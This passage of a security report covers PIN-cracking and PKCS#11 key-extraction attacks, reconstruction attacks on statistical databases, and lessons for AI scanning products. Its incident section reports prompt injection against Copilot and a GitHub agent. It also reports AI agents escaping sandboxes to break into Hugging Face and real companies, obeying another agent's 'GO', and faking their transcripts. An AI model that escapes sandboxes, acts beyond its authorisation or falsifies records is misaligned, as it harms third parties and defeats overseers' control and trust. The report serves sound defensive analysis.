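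Suppose the programmer supplies a table that turns 7 into 1 and every other digit into 0, then submits the guess 0000. A "yes" means that the PIN contains no 7. The programmer needs at most ten guesses of this kind to learn which digits the PIN contains, and at most 36 more to find their order. This simple method takes about 24 guesses on average.

The faster method chooses each table and guess so that the answer rules out about half of the remaining PINs. In one run, the number of candidates fell from 10,000 to 4,096 and then to 1,695, and after 13 questions only one was left. An average of 15 questions is close to the best possible, because 13 yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2¹³, or 8,192, PINs, which is fewer than the 10,000 possible.

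The designers had limited each answer to one bit without limiting the questions. A scanner that reported only whether code contained a flaw would have the same weakness, since its user could locate the flaw by repeatedly halving the code and scanning each half.

With the faster method, a programmer could find about 7,000 PINs in a lunch break. At a withdrawal limit of £300 per card, the potential theft rose from £7,200 to £2.1 million. Bond and Zieliński tested the attack on an IBM module and extracted PINs.

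The attack needs encrypted versions of particular guesses, but stopping programmers from encrypting their own guesses wouldn't be enough to block it. Bond and Zieliński designed a version that instead reuses an encrypted PIN that a customer has typed correctly. It varies the table slightly and also changes the "offset", a number that lets customers choose a new PIN, and it takes 16.5 guesses on average. An alarm after three wrong guesses in a row wouldn't reliably catch it, because the attacker can guess just before the customer's own correct entry resets the count.

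A module can reject every table except the usual one, but some banks use their own tables. For those banks, full protection requires a cryptographic check that somebody has authorised the table.

Berkman and Ostrovsky, in *The Unbearable Lightness of PIN Cracking*, described later attacks that could expose a PIN with even fewer commands, only one or two. One attack used only the command that re-encrypts a PIN as it travels between banks, which the network needs to operate. Zetter (2009), in *PIN Crackers Nab Holy Grail of Bank Card Security*, reported a Verizon investigator's conclusion that hackers were stealing large numbers of PINs, including encrypted ones that they had found a way to crack.

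### Permitted commands that together reveal a key

PKCS#11 is a standard set of commands for security modules, smart cards and similar devices. A user can mark a key as "sensitive", which means the device must never reveal it unencrypted. *On the Security of PKCS #11* (Clulow, 2003) showed that two permitted commands could reveal such a key.

One command "wraps" a key by encrypting it with another key, so that its owner can store a backup or move it to a different device. Another command decrypts ordinary data. Suppose K₁ is a sensitive key, and the device allows K₂ both to wrap keys and to decrypt data. The attacker needs only two steps:

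```
wrap(K₁, K₂)   → c
decrypt(c, K₂) → K₁
```

The wrap command releases K₁ only in encrypted form, c, as the rules require. But c looks like any other encrypted data, so the decrypt command decrypts it and returns K₁ to the user.

Forbidding keys that can both wrap other keys and decrypt data isn't enough, because a wrapped key carries no record of its permitted uses. A user can import the same key twice, once for each use. Clulow also found that a user could make the device wrap a sensitive key with a public key whose private counterpart the user held. Or the user could export a double-length key, import its halves as separate keys and search for each by trial and error. For DES, an older cipher, this means two searches through 2⁵⁶ keys instead of one through 2¹¹².

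Manufacturers could prevent some of these attacks themselves, but others required a change to the standard, which Clulow warned might break compatibility with existing systems.

### Testing and repairing the devices

*Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues, 2010) presents Tookan, a tool that automates the search for such attacks. Tookan probes a device to determine which commands it supports and how it restricts them. It uses the results to build a formal model of the device, and a model checker searches for a sequence of commands that would expose a sensitive key. Tookan then tries the sequence on the real device.

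The researchers tested 17 commercial devices. Nine were vulnerable, and the other eight had severely restricted functions. Their project page covers slightly more products. Every device listed there that could wrap sensitive keys was open to attack, and the rest avoided attacks by omitting that function. Some devices violated the standard by returning the value of a sensitive key to anyone who requested it, so an attacker didn't need a special sequence of commands.

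The group also proposed a safer configuration, in which a newly created key can either encrypt and decrypt data or wrap and unwrap keys. A key that enters the device by unwrapping can encrypt data and unwrap other keys, but it can't decrypt or wrap. Someone who imports a second copy of a wrapping key therefore can't use it to decrypt what the original wrapped.

Tookan found no attack on this configuration, but that is weaker evidence of security than a proof. Stanley-Oakes (2018), in *A Provably Secure PKCS#11 Configuration Without Authenticated Attributes*, found that the configuration fails a stricter definition of security. An attacker can encrypt a key of their own as if it were data and then tell the device to unwrap the result. The device then holds a key the attacker knows, so the attacker can read any data the device encrypts with it. Stanley-Oakes added a restriction that stops users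 from encrypting keys as data, and proved the resulting configuration secure even if the attacker obtains some of the other keys by different means.

Such an analysis may no longer apply after a small addition to the system. Caml Crush, a program that blocks dangerous commands before they reach a device, used the 2010 configuration but also let users compute authentication codes, which show whether anyone has altered a message. Stanley-Oakes pointed out that a user could create an encryption key, wrap it and import it again as an authentication key. Sharing a key in this way makes some otherwise secure encryption and authentication methods completely insecure.

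Companies that rent security modules in the cloud often can't remove commands, because the provider offers only the standard set. *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* (Focardi and Luccio, 2021) keeps all the commands and separates the users instead. Ordinary applications can use every command, but the module wraps their sensitive keys only with keys that a security officer has marked as trusted. Special users called key managers create the trusted keys and must never allow those keys to encrypt or decrypt data.

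A proof tool verified that an attacker in full control of an application can't extract the protected keys, for any number of users, keys and sessions. The proof covers a significant part of the standard and assumes that the key managers and the security officer follow the rules. Focardi and Luccio also showed how to apply the configuration to Amazon's CloudHSM service.

The standard has improved more slowly. Version 2.40 added a form of encryption that could protect a wrapped key's permissions. But *How to wrap it up*, a formally verified proposal for fixing the problem, says applications could still use the new commands to obtain an unencrypted key. OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 3.2* (2025) describes rogue programs that change the commands sent to a device, and still says such attacks can't compromise sensitive keys, a claim Clulow disputed in 2003.

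Even a perfect module can't prevent every misuse of the key it protects. An attacker who controls a bank's payment software may be unable to copy the signing key but can still use the module to sign fraudulent payments. The bank can stop this by cutting off the attacker's access, which wouldn't work if the attacker had a copy of the key.

### How two totals reveal one salary

Statistical databases protect records instead of keys. Suppose a company has 50 employees, and its database gives salary totals only for groups of at least 20. An analyst asks for the total for all employees and gets £2,100,000, then asks for the total for everyone except lawyers and gets £2,035,000. If the company has only one lawyer, the analyst now knows that the lawyer earns £65,000.

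Both questions concern large groups, and both answers are permitted. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork gives a similar example about a medical condition and notes that encrypting the data would not help, because the database is working correctly when it reveals the secret.

The database could check each question against earlier ones and refuse any answer that would complete such a pair. Dwork explains that this checking can be computationally infeasible, and that a refusal can itself reveal something. Suppose an analyst learns that the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Carol is £90,000, then asks for the higher of Ann's and Ben's salaries. An answer below £90,000 would show that Carol earns £90,000, so the database refuses to give it. But it would not need to refuse an answer of £90,000, so the refusal also reveals Carol's salary.

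If the database adds random noise to each answer, an analyst can reduce the error by repeating a question and averaging the replies. If the noise is typically about £10,000, averaging 10,000 replies reduces the error to about £100. The database could store its first reply and repeat it, but the analyst could then ask the same question in different words, for example by replacing "over 40" with "not 40 or under". In a rich enough query language, no program can always tell whether two questions are equivalent.

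### Rebuilding records from approximate answers

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, proved that no choice of small errors can solve this problem. In their model, a database holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether they have a certain disease. An analyst can choose any group and ask how many of its members have the disease. If every reply is within E of the true number, an analyst who asks about every group can reconstruct the database with at most 4E mistakes.

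In Dwork's proof, the analyst considers every possible database and discards any that disagrees with one of the replies by more than E. The true database is never discarded, so at least one candidate remains. For the group of people who don't have the disease, the true count is zero, so the reply was at most E, and any remaining candidate's count can be at most E higher than the reply. That candidate is therefore wrong about at most 2E of these people. The same argument gives at most 2E mistakes among the people who do have the disease, or 4E altogether. In a database of 1,000 people with errors of up to two, the analyst gets at least 992 people right.

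Nobody could ask about every group that can be formed from 1,000 people, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. But if the errors are much smaller than √n, where n is the number of people, the attack needs only a number of questions roughly proportional to n. Dwork describes a later version that works even if more than a fifth of the answers are wildly wrong.

The threshold of √n matters because any survey's sampling error is about that size, or on the order of 100 for a survey of 10,000 people. Statisticians would like the noise they add for privacy to be smaller than this. Dwork and Nissim explain in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that, because of the theorem, the database must either limit the total number of questions to well below n or add so much noise that it becomes almost useless.

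Researchers at the US Census Bureau used the tables published from the 2010 census to reconstruct a list of individual records, then compared the list with the confidential returns. The bureau treated the matches as a reason to adopt a new method of protection for the 2020 census. Critics replied that many of the matches would have occurred by chance. A raw count of matches is weak evidence unless it is compared with the number expected by chance. In Dinur and Nissim's model, someone who tossed a coin for each person would get about half of the entries right, and in a crowded neighbourhood, an invented 35-year-old woman will often match a real one.

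### Differential privacy as a budget

The bureau's new method was differential privacy, which grew out of the failure of a more ambitious goal. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977 that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork shows why a useful database can't achieve this. Suppose somebody knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that gives average heights will then reveal Turing's height, even if he isn't in it.

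Differential privacy instead limits the extra risk that a person takes by being in the database. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in whether they include one person's record, and let K be the randomised program that produces the answers. The program is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so including a person's record can make any outcome at most 10.5% more likely. For example, if an insurer that consults the database would have a 10% chance of rejecting someone whose record isn't in it, including the record can raise that chance to only about 11%. This holds whatever else the insurer knows.

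The limit also works as a budget. If the database gives two answers with independent noise, the two factors multiply to give e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the values of ε add up. The database's operator can set a total in advance, divide it among the questions and stop answering when it runs out.

The operator gives up accuracy to get privacy. A common method adds noise whose average size is the most that one person could change the answer, divided by ε. If nobody in the company with 50 employees can earn more than £200,000, and ε = 1, the noise in a salary total averages £200,000. This hides the lawyer's £65,000, but it is almost 10% of the total. If the operator spreads the same budget over ten totals, the average noise in each is £2 million, and the answers are useless. For a company with 50,000 employees and the same average pay, £2 million is only about 0.1% of the total. Differential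 privacy therefore preserves facts about large groups more accurately than facts about small ones.

### What carries over to AI models

A constrained AI product protects both the model's weights and its know-how. The weights are an exact secret, like a key, and a limit on output protects them well. If a model has a trillion one-byte weights and each finding can carry at most 6,000 bits, smuggling the weights out through findings would take more than a billion findings.

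Know-how can't be defined as exactly as a key. A model checker can determine whether a sequence of commands outputs K₁, because K₁ is one particular value, but it has no test for whether a reader has learned to write exploits. Partial leaks of know-how also matter more. Someone who knows half the bits of a 256-bit key still has 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try, whereas someone who knows half of an attack may be able to work out the rest. On the other hand, a single finding exposes one flaw and very little of the model's general skill, while a stolen key exposes everything it protects.

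The proofs about security modules also rely on a small set of commands with exact rules. A scanner has few commands too, but one of them accepts any program as input and returns text from a model whose behaviour nobody can describe with exact rules. Researchers could still formally model the ordinary software around the scanner and use a tool like Tookan to search for harmful combinations of permitted steps, such as passing a Claude Security project to a new owner who isn't allowed to open the code.

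Like the decimalisation table, the scanner's threat model is a user-supplied input that has a legitimate purpose but can also affect what the answer reveals. A builder should therefore assume that an attacker will choose every setting that a customer can edit. The PIN attack that used the offset also shows that protecting only the most obvious setting may not be enough.

Differential privacy is harder to apply. Dwork and Naor explain in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that a private database should let analysts learn about the population as a whole while protecting individuals. A model's hacking skill is similarly general knowledge, built up from many examples. Training with differential privacy could keep a model from repeating one person's record, but it isn't designed to remove a general skill. It also wouldn't suit security findings, because the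 noise it adds would make them useless. A provider could still use it to publish statistics about its customers, such as the share whose systems have a critical flaw.

A budget is more useful because it is attached to the data rather than to each user. Attackers can get around per-user limits on an AI model by opening more accounts, but this gains them nothing if all analysts draw on the same budget. A scanner's provider could similarly cap the findings it releases about each codebase across all accounts. But a user could disguise a copy of the code to get a new allowance, and honest companies that share a popular library would use up one another's allowance. The provider would also have no principled way to set the cap, since one critical finding may be enough for an attack.

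The history of PKCS#11 also suggests that providers should remove risky functions early. The devices that resisted attack did so by offering less functionality, and the others were hard to repair because existing software depended on the flawed commands. Claude Security is still in beta, so Anthropic could change what a finding contains more easily now than later. But customers can already export findings, including the explanations of how to attack each flaw, and the more systems they build around those explanations, the harder the explanations will be to remove.

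## Incidents in which AI systems misused or exceeded their access

Researchers looking for weaknesses carried out most of the attacks on security modules and statistical databases. Researchers have found similar weaknesses in AI assistants, but in 2026 AI agents also got past their limits during testing, with no attacker involved.

### An email that could make Copilot leak files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the emails, documents and chats that the employee can open. In June 2025, Aim Security described a flaw in Copilot that it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An outsider could send the employee an email with planted instructions. If Copilot later drew on that email to answer an unrelated question, it might put confidential text into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser would then contact the address automatically, sending the text to the attacker.

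Copilot was a confused deputy because it used the employee's file access on behalf of an outsider. Microsoft used a filter to catch planted instructions and restricted outside links and images, but Aim's researchers found ways around these defenses. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers.

Data labels might not have prevented this leak, because FIDES doesn't check answers to the user, and here the data leaked through the answer. A designer would have to require permission to load images, or display answers in a form that can't trigger web requests. The same applies to a scanner whose findings appear in a browser or in Slack, since messaging tools often load previews of links. Otherwise, an instruction hidden in the scanned code could make the scanner leak that code through its findings.

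### A public message that led to private code

In May 2025, the company Invariant Labs demonstrated a similar problem with a connector that lets AI agents use GitHub. The agent had access to all of its user's repositories, public and private. On a typical public repository, anyone can post an issue, which is a message about a problem. The researchers planted instructions in such an issue and asked the agent to look through the open issues. The agent then copied information from private repositories into a public one.

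The limits on the agent's access failed because they allowed far more than the task needed. Invariant said that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the connector alone and advised users to limit each session to one repository.

The controls from the experiments fit this case well. An agent with a capability for only the public repository could not have opened the private ones, whatever instructions the issue contained. Even if the agent had read the private code, CaMeL and FIDES would probably have blocked the last step, because the code's permitted readers would not have included the public.

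### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a secret called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents with reduced safeguards, in sandboxes that had no internet access and were meant to keep the agents apart. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran internally. Artifactory had its own internet connection for downloading packages.

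According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found a way to make Artifactory send other web requests for them. Like the compiler in Hardy's example, Artifactory used its own access on behalf of users who lacked it, since it was allowed to use the internet and the agents were not.

The agents also left each other messages in Artifactory by creating directories whose names contained the text. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on this message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

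Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting the programs. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

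On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. A day later, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They reached dozens of servers and took some private data before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. They also used an application on the cloud platform Modal as a base for the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents got in through a customer's "unsecured, user-hosted public endpoint" and that Modal's own systems were not compromised. From 13 to 19 July, agents broke further into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

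### What would have stopped the break-in

The internet restriction failed because it covered the agents but not a service they could use. Miller and Shapiro's method of tracing connections would have shown a path from each agent through Artifactory to the internet. OpenAI could have removed this path by giving the agents a fixed, read-only set of packages. That change would also have removed the message board, which was a storage channel in Lampson's sense.

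Limiting Artifactory to approved package sites would have been less reliable, because the agents also found zero-day vulnerabilities in Artifactory and gained administrator access. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that nobody can get around the checkpoint. That assumption is much easier to defend for a small verified kernel such as seL4 than for a commercial package service.

Some newer controls address another failure, in which agents accepted instructions from one another. One agent hesitated because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised, but it continued after another agent posted "GO" on the board. FIDES would have treated that message as untrusted data that could not justify an action. IntentCap would have ruled out Hugging Face as a target because no user had named it. But either system would have needed a policy for agents whose job was to run almost any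 command they chose, and nobody has shown that agents could still do that job under such a policy.

OpenAI also missed chances to notice the problem. An internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The people who handled an Artifactory outage in early July did not know how significant this was, so they rebuilt the service and let testing resume. Agents had recreated the board by 8 July. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

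Records of what an agent did can also be unreliable. Some agents learned to fake parts of their own transcripts, making it look as if they had run a different command. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it saw were small, but more careful fakes would have been harder to detect. A provider should therefore record an agent's actions somewhere the agent can't alter, such as in the harness that carries them out.

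OpenAI has since begun building more isolated sandboxes, along with network controls meant to prevent one compromised service from providing access to the internet. It now requires monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning during training and tests in which they use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work.

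### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Irregular had built the exercises, which required the models to retrieve a flag from a fictional network. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where they could look. The internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

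In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the company was real but did not stop. In another exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in that transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

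Mythos 5 caused the third incident by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which installed new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the scanner's credentials to Mythos, which used them to get into the company's database.

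That scanner's task was narrow, but it included running strangers' code, and that code could reach credentials. A vulnerability scanner that builds a customer's program or runs its tests would face the same danger. It should run the code in a separate environment with no credentials and no internet access.

In July, Anthropic judged that these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, but it changed that view after a longer study. Mythos 5 had often written that it was in a simulation, but making the evidence against this clearer did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. A wider scan of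 about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Anthropic tested which of its safeguards would have caught the three main incidents. The classifiers used with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Anthropic believes a closed network connection, which works regardless of how anyone interprets the model's reasoning, would have prevented all of these incidents.

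Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company changed. A classifier now blocks escape attempts before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must by default use sandboxes with no internet access, check before every test that there is no access, and keep access keys outside the sandbox. They must also confirm that each task can be solved, because agents tend to look for other routes when it can't. Prompts must state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment.

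The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a similar exercise, with the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute no longer enables internet access by default. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after such disclosures.

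### Whether newer models escape less

Kovacs reported fewer sandbox escapes by Mythos 5.2. The report's summary gave no rates, but Anthropic published some rates two weeks later. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses. Something outside each sandbox, such as a file or a set of credentials, would help the model finish its task. The whole test ran inside a second, stronger sandbox.

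*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, reached or tried to reach outside resources in 21% to 32% of more than 1,700 scenarios, and used them without reasonable authorisation in 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate of unauthorised use was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5, the model that Anthropic first put behind Claude Security. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) gives the same figures for Mythos 5 and the newest models.

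Simple instructions also cut the models' attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. The instructions told the models what kind of sandbox they were in and what they could access, and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission. When Anthropic added a tool for reporting weaknesses and a check on each command, misuse fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models.

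This is a large improvement, but the tests measure what a model tends to do when a hole exists, and Anthropic warns that these measures don't replace a properly configured sandbox. Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in separate audits, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Those audits did not use the Siren scenarios, so they don't show how much of the improvement would disappear in real work.

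### Why incidents are poor evidence of risk

Known incidents can show that a failure is possible, but rarely how common it is. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The UK tests found nine in 43, or about one in five. Both sets of tests included Mythos 5. The rates probably differ mainly because the internet was open in all the UK runs, whereas most of Anthropic's cyber tests had no connection. Neither rate estimates the risk from a customer's scan, in which nobody tells the model to attack anything and more safeguards are active.

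Many successful attacks probably go unseen. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months, even though Anthropic had the full transcript. An AI company can search its records for misconduct by its own agents, but the victim of an outside attacker has no such records, and a company whose assistant leaks a file may never find out.

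The incidents also provide little evidence about constrained interfaces. Copilot and the GitHub agent take open-ended requests from their users. The agents in the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK tests could run commands freely, and their task was to break into something. None of these cases involved a customer abusing a product such as Claude Security.

Such abuse would be hard to recognise, because a scan of stolen code looks like any other scan. If a thief broke in using a flaw that the scan found, the victim might discover the intrusion but couldn't tell whether the attacker had learned of the flaw from a scanner, from another model or by reading the code. The provider would have a record of the scan but might never hear about the attack. A lack of public reports would therefore be weak evidence that customers don't misuse these products.
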